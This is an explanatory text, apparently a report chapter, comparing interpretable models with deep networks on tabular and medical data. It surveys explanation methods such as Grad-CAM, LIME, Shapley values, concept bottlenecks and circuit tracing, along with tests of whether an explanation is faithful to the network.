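Rudin gives a more general argument for expecting a simple model to perform well. Any set of records is finite, so many different models will fit it almost equally well. If this set of good models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She suspects that it often is large, because quite different learning methods tend to reach similar accuracy on the same tabular data. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, yet an additive model did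 just as well on the data. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) make the stronger claim that one can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable. The Rashomon argument doesn't establish this, because it gives a reason to look for a simple model but can't guarantee one for a particular dataset.

Rudin answers several objections:

- **Companies need secrecy to make a profit.** She accepts that this is a real obstacle and sees no way round it except policy. A public body could pay a lump sum for a model and then publish it.
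- **People will game a model they can read.** She replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so an applicant who pays off debts to raise it becomes a better risk. This works for debts, though less well for anything an applicant can misstate.
- **Interpretable models take more work.** Finding the best short rule list is a hard computing problem, and experts have to help choose the inputs. Rudin thinks the work costs less than a flawed decision. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.
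- **Black boxes find hidden patterns.** She says that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if its designer makes it flexible enough.
- **Small changes in the data can produce a different tree or rule list.** Rudin regards this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. An applicant refused under one version and accepted under another, equally accurate one might disagree.

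Cynthia Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital can ask suppliers for that figure without waiting for legislation.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, agrees with Rudin that a more complex model is not always more accurate, but maintains that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in some situations. Benchmarks now give a fairly good idea of which situations those are.

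### What readability costs on different kinds of data

For tables of measurements, the most useful comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, included the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model with pairwise terms. These are AUC scores on four of the datasets, using the best result for each kind of model:

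| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best other system | Margin on the EBM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.673 | ±0.008 |
| Serious trouble repaying credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | ±0.002 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 | ±0.010 |
| Telling good customers from bad | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.748 | ±0.019 |

On the credit data, given 1,000 pairs of borrowers in which one ran into trouble and the other didn't, the EBM would rank 865 pairs correctly and the best system 867. A lender that must give accurate reasons for each refusal would have little cause to give up readability for such a small gain. On a drug-design dataset, the EBM did much worse than the best model, with a typical error of 0.853 against 0.734.

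*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. Suppose a drug is dangerous only to patients who are over 80, have weak kidneys and take a second drug. An additive model that combines inputs only in pairs can't express that, so it will overstate the danger for patients with two of the three features or understate it for those with all three.

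The gap has grown since 2025 because of pretrained tabular networks. Developers train such a network on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital then gives it a table of past patients with known outcomes, and it predicts a new patient's outcome without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks 99 methods, and these networks take the top places. The ratings work as in chess, so a lead of 400 points means winning on about ten datasets for every one lost. Kumo-Tabular has 1,957 points and TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859, compared with about 1,410 for the best conventional tree-based method, 1,254 for the EBM and 988 for a linear model. At those ratings, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97% of datasets.

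Ratings depend on how often a method wins, regardless of the margin. On average across the 51 datasets, the best method's error was 20.6% lower than the EBM's, compared with 14.4% in the 2025 results. It was 17.1% lower than the best tree-based method's, so the EBM is much closer in error to the older black boxes than to the new networks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on that network, likewise puts its error within about 7% of the best.

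Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference on tabular data was therefore a better summary of the methods available in 2018 than of those available now. The claim may still hold for a particular hospital or lender. TabArena splits each dataset at random, so it doesn't test how well a model performs at a different hospital or in a later year. It also keeps the inputs fixed, whereas Rudin assumes that people will read the model, find faults in the data and improve the inputs. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that methods differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while improving the data in this way brought significant gains.

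The pretrained networks are also harder to explain than ordinary networks, because each prediction depends on the table of past patients as well as the new patient's values.

An organisation that wants an interpretable model should try several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and methods that search for a formula did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which method would do best on it.

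Deep networks perform far better than any interpretable model on images, sound and free text. In a table, "age" means the same thing in every row, so an interpretable model can use a curve to show how its prediction changes with age. A curve for the pixel in row 200, column 310 of a chest X-ray would be meaningless, because that pixel might show a rib in one patient and lung in another. A deep network learns to recognise a nodule wherever it appears and whatever its size. It can also recognise the same word spoken by different voices at different speeds, and distinguish "no sign of pneumonia" from "signs of pneumonia, no fever" in a doctor's notes, although the two phrases share most of their words. Some networks compare parts of an image with stored examples as part of their calculation, but they are still deep networks.

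The pneumonia data included X-ray findings such as a collapsed lung only because somebody had already read the images. In a hybrid system, a network would read them.

### Comparing the two on a hospital's own patients

The emergency department described earlier wants to send low-risk pneumonia patients home. It trains an additive model and a deep network on the same older records, puts equal effort into tuning each, and tests both on the 10,000 most recent patients. The figures that follow are invented.

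Each model picks the 4,000 patients it ranks as safest to send home. Of the patients the additive model picked, 48 died, compared with 40 of those the network picked. Both models picked 30 of the same patients who died, so 18 mistakes were unique to the additive model and 10 to the network. The network's advantage of 8 has a standard error of about √(18 + 10) = 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 18. The network might make 18 fewer mistakes per 10,000 patients than the additive model, or about 2 more.

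Doctors then read every curve in the additive model and ask whether it would still be true of a patient who had not yet received any treatment. They find that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and they correct that curve. The corrected model no longer picks 150 asthmatic patients, of whom one died, and instead picks the next 150 patients on its list, of whom four died. Deaths among the patients it picks rise from 48 to 51, so by this count the correction makes the model worse and widens the network's lead to 11.

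Suppose the network also picked those 150 asthmatic patients to send home. Only one of them died, but they had been in intensive care. If 8% would have died at home, that is 12 deaths instead of one, and the network's total rises from 40 to 51, which erases its lead. If the true figure is above 8%, the network is the more dangerous model, even though it scored higher on the accuracy test. The hospital could add a rule that no asthmatic patient goes home on the network's advice, but it would not know to do this if it hadn't read the additive model. Training a readable model is therefore worthwhile even for a hospital that expects to use the network.

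Before seeing the results, the hospital should decide how large a lead would justify giving up readability, for example by estimating how many mistakes readability prevents. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have a wrong measurement that makes their risk look too low. In a trial, doctors catch 90 of these errors with the additive model and 60 with the network and its post-hoc explanation. If one in ten of the 30 additional patients missed with the network would die at home, using the network would lead to three more deaths per 10,000 patients from these errors. The hospital should then want good evidence that the network's lead is more than three lives per 10,000 patients. It may reasonably ask for a larger lead to allow for harmful patterns in the network that nobody has found.

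An interval from −2 to 18 isn't good evidence of a lead above three. If the true lead is 8, the hospital would need about 43,000 test patients before the whole interval was likely to lie above three. Few hospitals have that many, so a small lead will usually remain unproven. In that case, the hospital should use the model its doctors can read.

With images, the result is usually clear much sooner. Suppose the hospital tests a network that reads chest X-rays against a points score that uses only blood tests and vital signs, on 500 patients known to have pneumonia. With the same number of false alarms, the score misses 120 patients and the network misses 40. If 100 patients are missed only by the score and 20 only by the network, the network finds 80 more cases, with an interval from about 60 to 100. The hospital should use the network, because no plausible benefit from readability would make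 up for missing at least 60 more cases in 500.

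## Getting explanations from a deep network

A hospital that uses a deep network to read X-rays can't get reasons by printing part of the computation, as MYCIN's users could, because the network's weights have no assigned meaning. A unit in the middle of the network may output 0.7 for a particular scan, but nobody has defined what that unit measures.

Watching what makes a unit respond is often little help, because many units respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*. The usual theory is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose two units represent three concepts in a network that reads scans. A nodule sets the units to 1 and 0, fluid sets them to 0 and 1, and a pacemaker sets both to 0.7. If both units read 0.7, the scan may show a pacemaker,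 or it may show a faint nodule and a little fluid. Some researchers now dispute how common this mixing is, but even they must study a network at length before they can say what its units do.

Most explanation methods avoid the problem by working out how the output depends on the inputs, which already have names or, in an image, positions.

### Gradients and heat maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. If the network computes an output f from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the gradient for input i is ∂f/∂xᵢ. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel of an X-ray, and a program can colour each pixel by the size of its gradient. The coloured map shows which pixels would change the output most if they became slightly brighter or darker.

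The pixels with the largest gradients may not be the ones that produced the score. The same problem can arise with a single measurement. Suppose a network adds 5 points of risk for each degree of fever above 38°C, up to 40°C, and nothing beyond that. A patient at 41°C has 10 points from the fever, but the gradient for temperature is zero because another tenth of a degree would not change the score. One remedy, called integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference value to the patient's own. It gives the correct 10 points if the reference is 38°C but none if it is 40°C, so somebody has to choose a sensible reference.

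Grad-CAM is a common method for medical images. The later layers of an image network produce a set of coarse maps, A¹ to Aᴷ, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the pneumonia score over all the positions in that map. It then computes

heat map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … + αₖAᴷ),

and lays the result over the scan in colour. The red areas are those where patterns that raise the pneumonia score were strongest.

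Grad-CAM maps are coarser than they look. Many networks shrink a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid by the layer that Grad-CAM uses. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient, each cell is a 5 cm square, so the map can't outline a 1 cm nodule. The edges look smooth because software blurs the squares together. The map also shows where the network responded, but not why. A red patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network responded to pneumonia, a broken rib or a wire lying on the chest.

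### LIME and Shapley values

LIME needs no access to the network's insides. It makes many altered versions of one case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a photograph, it alters the image by hiding patches. The fitted sum g is the one with the lowest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for each input that g uses,

where z is an altered version, f(z) is the network's output for it, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for versions closer to the original case. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

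Suppose a network puts the risk of a complication at 10% for patients with neither of two findings, 20% for those with finding A alone, 10% for those with finding B alone, and 50% for those with both. Say LIME is explaining the result for a patient with both findings, and it gives the actual patient a weight of 1, the two versions with one finding removed a weight of 1/4 each, and the version with neither finding 1/16. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting sum gives 34 percentage points to A and 24 to B. If all four versions count equally, it gives 25 to A and 15 to B. Neither weighting is the correct one, and choices like this help explain how two methods can give different reasons for the same alert, as happened in the Australian intensive-care interviews.

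Shapley values avoid the choice of weights by using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the network's output when it has only the inputs in S. The formula amounts to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes when it arrives. With two findings there are two orders:

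| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 50 − 20 = 30 points |
| B first, then A | 50 − 10 = 40 points | 10 − 10 = 0 points |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

The shares add up exactly to the 40 points between 10% and 50%, which makes them attractive to use in a short list of reasons. But B's share of 15 points doesn't show that B alone has no effect on the risk. A doctor who reads "B: +15" might expect a patient with only B to have a risk of 25%, but the network gives 10%. The doctor might also expect this patient's risk without B to be 35%, but the network gives 20%. A more informative screen would give 10 points to A, none to B and 30 to the combination. With 46 inputs, as in the pneumonia data, there are 1,035 possible pairs, so the screen could show only those with the largest effects.

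The full calculation for 46 inputs would need about 70 trillion sets, so programs such as SHAP use samples or shortcuts. A network can't run with an input missing, so to get its output "without B", these programs usually fill the gap with values from other patients. As with the lender's reasons for refusal, the shares depend on which people the program compares the patient with. Filling gaps can also create impossible patients, such as a pregnant woman of 80, and the network's output for such a case is no use to the doctor.

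*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that a second model built to explain a network must be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful one would make the network interpretable. This argument fits LIME, which builds a second model, but it fits Shapley values less well. When calculated in full, Shapley values are exact averages of the network's own outputs, and they mislead mainly when the filled-in cases are unrealistic or when readers mistake an average for an effect.

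LIME and Shapley values are useful to a doctor who wants to know which findings influenced the network's output and in which direction. They don't reliably show how that output would change if one finding were different.

### Similar cases and counterfactual explanations

Another way to explain an output is to show past cases that resemble the current one. Preece and colleagues put a traffic photograph between two training photographs, one with a slightly lower probability of congestion and one with a slightly higher probability. They describe examples as a traditional choice of subject experts, and doctors learn from cases. The program can find similar cases by comparing the values of the units in a late layer of the network. If those cases look nothing like the current patient, that is a useful sign to the doctor that the patient is unusual. But the display shows only that the network treats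 the cases alike, which might be because the images came from the same make of scanner.

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search. The program looks for the altered case x′ that is closest to the real case x and has a different outcome:

find the x′ with the smallest distance from x such that f(x′) gives approval.

The hard part is finding a change that is possible in real life. Suppose a network takes an applicant's income, debts and the ratio between them as inputs. An applicant earns $30,000 and owes $13,500, so the ratio is 45%. A careless search might report that the applicant would get the loan if the ratio were 40% and the income and debts stayed the same, which is impossible. If the program recalculates the ratio whenever it changes the income or debts, it finds that the applicant could get the loan by paying off $1,500 or earning $3,750 more.

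The lender has to write down other limits too. Age only goes up, nobody can undo a bankruptcy, and a new qualification takes years, during which the applicant's age and income will change. These limits form a small explicit model of an applicant's life, and without it the search will keep returning useless advice. Somebody must also decide how many dollars of income count as the same "distance" as a dollar of debt. Offering the applicant two or three different changes is often better than relying on one definition of the smallest change.

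For images, the closest counterfactual, which is the least altered version that changes the network's answer, is usually not useful to a doctor. Preece and colleagues describe adversarial examples, which are inputs altered as little as possible to make a network give a wrong answer. On an X-ray, the alteration may be a faint pattern of noise that no radiologist can see. The pattern correctly shows what changes the network's answer, but it has no medical meaning. Developers can instead use a second network to draw a realistic version of the scan, such as the same chest without the fluid. The doctor can understand that picture, but some of the changes in it may come from the second network's training.

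Users can also try changes for themselves. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Interactive systems that adapted to the user helped people understand the AI the most, but they were the least used. A loan officer who can change one entry and rerun the application can find out that B has no effect without A, which the list of shares would not show.

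### Networks built to show their reasons

Developers can also design a network so that part of its calculation is readable. They have to do this before training, so a hospital can't add it to a product it has already bought.

A prototype network stores small patches from training images and compares new images with them. It converts each patch of the new scan into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to each stored one, and adds up the results:

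score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ,

where sⱼ is the highest similarity between any patch of the scan and prototype j, and wⱼ is the weight of that prototype. The screen might show a patch of the patient's lung beside a patch from an earlier case of pneumonia, with a similarity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, contributing 2 points. The radiologist sees that this looks like that, and can disagree.

The sum accurately describes the last step, but ordinary network layers compute the similarity. The network may treat two patches as similar because of the shape of a shadow or because both scans are slightly overexposed, and the pictures don't show which. The hospital also needs permission to display parts of earlier patients' scans. Training is more complicated than for an ordinary network, which the developers should also train to measure any loss of accuracy.

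A concept bottleneck network has to pass through named concepts on its way to an answer. The first part reads the scan and gives a value from 0 to 1 for each concept on a list, such as a cloudy area or fluid. The second part calculates the answer from those values alone. Suppose it uses

log odds of pneumonia = −2 + 4 × cloudy area + 1 × fluid.

If the first part outputs 0.9 for a cloudy area and 0.2 for fluid, the total is 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 86%. A radiologist who sees that the cloudy area is actually a fold of skin can change the 0.9 to zero, and the probability falls to 14%. This design resembles the hybrid systems described earlier, except that the second part usually learns its weights from data and does not have to describe the disease.

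The main drawback is the time labelling takes. If 10,000 scans need labels for 20 concepts, at five seconds per label, radiologists will need about 280 hours. Accuracy may also fall if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. Some developers let extra, unnamed values pass to the second part to recover accuracy, but then part of the reason for the output is unreadable again.

Even without extra values, the concept values can also carry hidden information. Hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. If developers train both parts together to predict pneumonia, the first part may learn to output 0.95 for a cloudy area on a portable scan and 0.75 for an equally cloudy area on an ordinary one. With fluid at 0.2, the predicted probability of pneumonia is 88% for the portable scan and 77% for the ordinary one. The doctor reads both values as "cloudy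 area present" and can't see that the type of machine made the difference. Passing only a yes or no to the second part would remove this leak, but it would also discard uncertainty about whether the area is cloudy. Training the first part separately, on the concept labels alone, makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Finding concepts inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do and how they combine to produce an output. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to undo the mixing of concepts. It takes the values x of one layer and rewrites them as a long list f in which most entries are zero:

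f = max(0, Wx + b), and x̂ = Vf + c.

Training chooses W, V, b and c to keep |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) low. The first term is small when x̂ is an accurate copy of x, and the second is small when most of the entries f₁, f₂, … are zero and the rest are small. Researchers call the entries "features" and name each one by looking at the images or texts that activate it most strongly. We call them "internal features" to distinguish them from the inputs in a feature attribution.

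In the example with two units and three concepts, two descriptions perfectly fit a reading of 0.7 on both units. One is a pacemaker with strength 1, and the other is a nodule and fluid with strength 0.7 each. The penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours the pacemaker. This is usually right if faint nodules and fluid seldom occur together, but wrong for a patient who has both.

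*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and got internal features that were easier to interpret than the model's original values. Another AI model named the features, so a radiologist would still need to check the names. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that just ten internal features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. Ten named features would fit on a doctor's screen, but even in the best case about an eighth of the performance was lost. Developers can use these tools too. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to investigate why a medical model that answers questions about images changes its answer when somebody rewords the question. At the layer studied, about 77 internal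 features were active for each word or word fragment.

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the answer. Circuit tracing tries to supply the steps. Ameisen and colleagues train a replacement for parts of a language model, made of internal features that they can name. For one prompt, they draw a graph in which an arrow from one feature to another has the value

contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection.

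Researchers remove the weak arrows from the graph, group similar features by hand, and then test the result in the original model. When they suppress a group of features there, the output should change as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to ask about, the model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that the findings had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Weaker features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease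 were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease.

This is close to what a doctor would want, because it gives the suspected diagnosis, the findings behind it and the main alternative. But the researchers chose this textbook case because the method worked on it. Another prompt described a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether this suggestion came from comparing heart failure with a blocked artery or from something else. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their example doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts.

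### How much of a network researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for a smaller language model predicted the same next word or word fragment as that model in 50% of cases, on a test set that left out the easiest predictions.

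Some of the gaps are important. The graphs treat attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features for the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph for a multiple-choice medical question could have the same gap.

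*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that handles both images and text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to split a network's weights into simple pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. To test the split, they search for the most damaging way to remove the other pieces and check that the output stays about the same. They then used the pieces to edit by hand how a model predicts emotions. If this worked on a hospital's network, developers might be able to remove an asthma effect as directly as Caruana and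 colleagues removed a term. So far, the language model they have split up has 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) takes a more optimistic view, proposing that most units were never tangled and that researchers had misread them. A famous unit in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, apparently at random. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata counted each unit's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that roughly 90% had one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports further supporting work. *Media Monitor* also includes two sceptical replies. Chris Potts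 of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

The two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Cammarata estimated how many units have a function a person can describe, while Hilton's figure covers how the whole model works. Someone could know what most units do and still be unable to explain a particular output. If Cammarata is right, though, researchers could trace circuits in the network itself and wouldn't need an imperfect replacement for it.

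Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team's leader said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted (Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). One such tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's values that developers fit to labelled examples. They could use a probe to test whether an X-ray network encodes the presence of a chest drain, although a positive result wouldn't prove that the network uses that information. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's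 written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

These are developers' tasks, and the tools also suit developers better for practical reasons. The tools require access to the network's internal values, which a hospital that buys a product rarely has. Even after pruning, a graph can contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, more than an emergency doctor can study in the two minutes available. Developers can also choose which cases to study, while a doctor needs an explanation for whichever patient comes in.

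A partial explanation is also more useful to a developer than to an end user. If a graph shows that an X-ray network relied on a chest drain, the developer has found a fault, even if much of the network remains unexplained. But if a doctor sees a sensible chain from symptoms to diagnosis, the output may still be unsound, because the graph may leave out a bad reason. For now, end users are more likely to benefit indirectly, when developers use these tools to find and fix faults before a hospital buys the system.

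### Matching the methods to the user's tasks

The entries below assume that each explanation is faithful, which somebody has to test separately. Most of the methods do little to show whether a case is unusual or how uncertain an output is, so a hospital or lender needs a separate warning for unusual cases and a measured range for each output.

| Method | Check the inputs | Compare reasons | Notice an unusual case | See the uncertainty | Tell the affected person why | Say what would change the result |
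|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and Grad-CAM | Partly: may reveal a response to a label or wire | Location only | No | No | Can point to an area | Gradients only, for tiny changes |
| LIME and Shapley values | Partly: a wrong value may stand out if it counted heavily | Yes, but combinations are hidden | No | No | Yes, after rewording | No |
| Similar past cases | No | Partly: the user must guess what the cases share | Partly, if the nearest cases look different | Partly, if their outcomes vary | Partly | Partly, with a contrasting case |
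| Counterfactual explanation | Partly: shows whether a doubtful entry matters | Partly | No | Only how close the decision was | Yes, especially for loans | Yes, if the change is possible |
| Prototype network | No | Yes, by resemblance | Partly, if no prototype matches well | No | Yes, with pictures | No |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes, for concepts a person can see in the scan | Yes, unless information leaks | No | Partly, if the concept values are doubtful | Yes | Yes, by changing a concept |
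| Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | No | Sometimes, with an expert's help | No | No | Not yet | Developers can test it |

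## Checking that an explanation is true of the network

To test whether a plausible explanation is also faithful, someone has to change the network or its input and see whether the explanation and the output respond as they should. Some of these tests require the network's weights or retraining, so the supplier has to run them. A hospital or lender can run the rest on a finished product by feeding it altered cases.

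### Scrambling the weights

The first test to run can rule out an explanation method altogether. The tester replaces the weights of a pneumonia network with random numbers, which leaves it unable to detect pneumonia, and draws the heat map again. If the map hardly changes, the original map didn't describe what the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on networks trained on photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines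 in a picture without using a trained network. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and the heart, and a doctor could easily mistake that for evidence that the network had read the image carefully.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. Comparing such maps by eye is unreliable. Integrated gradients maps kept the visible shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation, although their pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original. Testers should therefore calculate the similarity between the maps.

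Whether a method passes also depends on the images and the threshold. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) found that Guided Backprop passed on chest X-rays. To pass, a method's map had to change at least as much as its maps differ between two randomly chosen scans. Chest X-rays look alike, which may have made the threshold easier to meet. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) likewise found that the result depends on the data. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it marks the pixels that mattered.

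### Removing what the explanation names

If a heat map is faithful, covering the red area should lower the network's score more than covering an area of the same size elsewhere. Suppose a network gives a scan a score of 0.83 for pneumonia. Covering the reddest tenth of the image lowers the score to 0.35, while covering a random tenth lowers it to 0.80 on average, so the map passes the test. It would have failed if covering the reddest tenth had also lowered the score only to 0.80.

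The earlier pneumonia specification included a version of this test for lists of findings. Replacing a listed finding with an average value had to move the score back. Such a test should check the direction of each effect rather than its exact size, because a Shapley share is an average and can differ from the effect of removing that one finding.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied the test to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They greyed out each chest X-ray one patch at a time, using 256 patches for most models, and recorded how much covering each patch changed the answer. They compared these changes with the model's attention map, which shows how much weight the model gave each part of the image while answering. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, where 1 would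 be perfect agreement and 0 none, so the patches that affected the answer more had, if anything, slightly less weight in the maps.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so no heat map could have explained much about its answers. Anyone buying such a model should test it without the image before looking at any heat maps.

An ordinary X-ray classifier did better. Sadanandan and Behzadan revealed an image to it gradually, and its score averaged 0.690 when they started with the pixels that the heat map ranked highest, compared with 0.666 when they revealed pixels in random order. The difference is small but statistically clear.

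Covering part of an image can mislead, because a grey square on a chest X-ray is unlike anything in the training data and may lower the score regardless of what it hides. The usual precaution is to repeat the test with another fill, such as blur. With CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, covering the area that radiologists had marked shifted the answer more than covering a random area did. The difference was 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with blur, so the grey fill did not cause it. On a second dataset, the same model showed no clear effect.

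A deletion test can also give a poor result for an accurate map. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, covering one lung may leave the network's pneumonia score high because the other lung is enough to produce it. In tabular data, replacing one lab value with an average can create a combination that no patient has, so it is safer to use values from similar patients.

### Making a small change

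A typing error that leaves the output unchanged should usually leave the reason for it unchanged too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), using models that sort reviews and news stories into categories. They took the top reason for an output to be the word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. They then altered the text by introducing typing errors, by deleting, reordering or replacing words, or by translating it into German and back, and checked whether the top word had changed. They ran 64,800 cases across six models, three datasets and 18 settings for the changes.

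| Model | Type | Number of weights | Cases in which the top word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110 million | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125 million | 46.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Decoder | 7 billion | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | Decoder | 8 billion | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | Decoder | 14 billion | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | Decoder | 70 billion | 8.3% |

An encoder takes in a whole text and outputs a label. A decoder is a language model that generates text, and here it had to generate the label. The encoders kept the same label in at least 99% of cases, even though their top words changed.

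Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83% of cases and the decoders' in 20%, while reordering words changed it in 69% and 22%. Synonyms and back-translation changed it in only 2% to 3% of cases for both kinds of model. Some of the changes were unavoidable because random deletion sometimes removes the top word itself. But Zhang and colleagues deleted at most 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so this should explain no more than about 12 of the 83 percentage points.

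Size alone, rather than architecture, could explain why the decoders are steadier, since even the smallest has 56 times as many weights as the larger encoder. Explaining an output this way also costs 636 times as much with the 70-billion-weight model as with BERT.

Leonelli blames unstable explanations on approximating a complicated model with a simpler one. Approximation can't be the only cause, because removing words one at a time measures the model directly and still gives unstable explanations. When the top word changes under this method, the model's dependence on its words has probably changed too, and the explanation may accurately reflect that change. LIME, which builds a simpler copy of the model, was less stable. In a comparison of 180 cases with BERT, its top word changed in 74% of cases, against 59% for word removal.

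A stable explanation can still be false. If a lender's software printed "missed payments" on every refusal, the stated reason would never change, even when it was wrong. Stability does matter to a lender, though, whichever part of the system causes the explanation to change. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected when the stated reason for a risk flag changed after a typing error was corrected.

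### Planting a known cause

The tests so far don't compare the explanation with one known to be correct. Developers can create such a comparison by planting a shortcut in the training data. For example, they could add a small letter to the corner of every pneumonia scan in the training set, but not to the other scans. The network will probably learn to look for the letter, and they can confirm this by adding it to healthy scans and checking that the pneumonia score rises. The heat map should then mark the letter. If it marks the lung instead, the method hides the network's reliance on a shortcut, which doctors need to know about.

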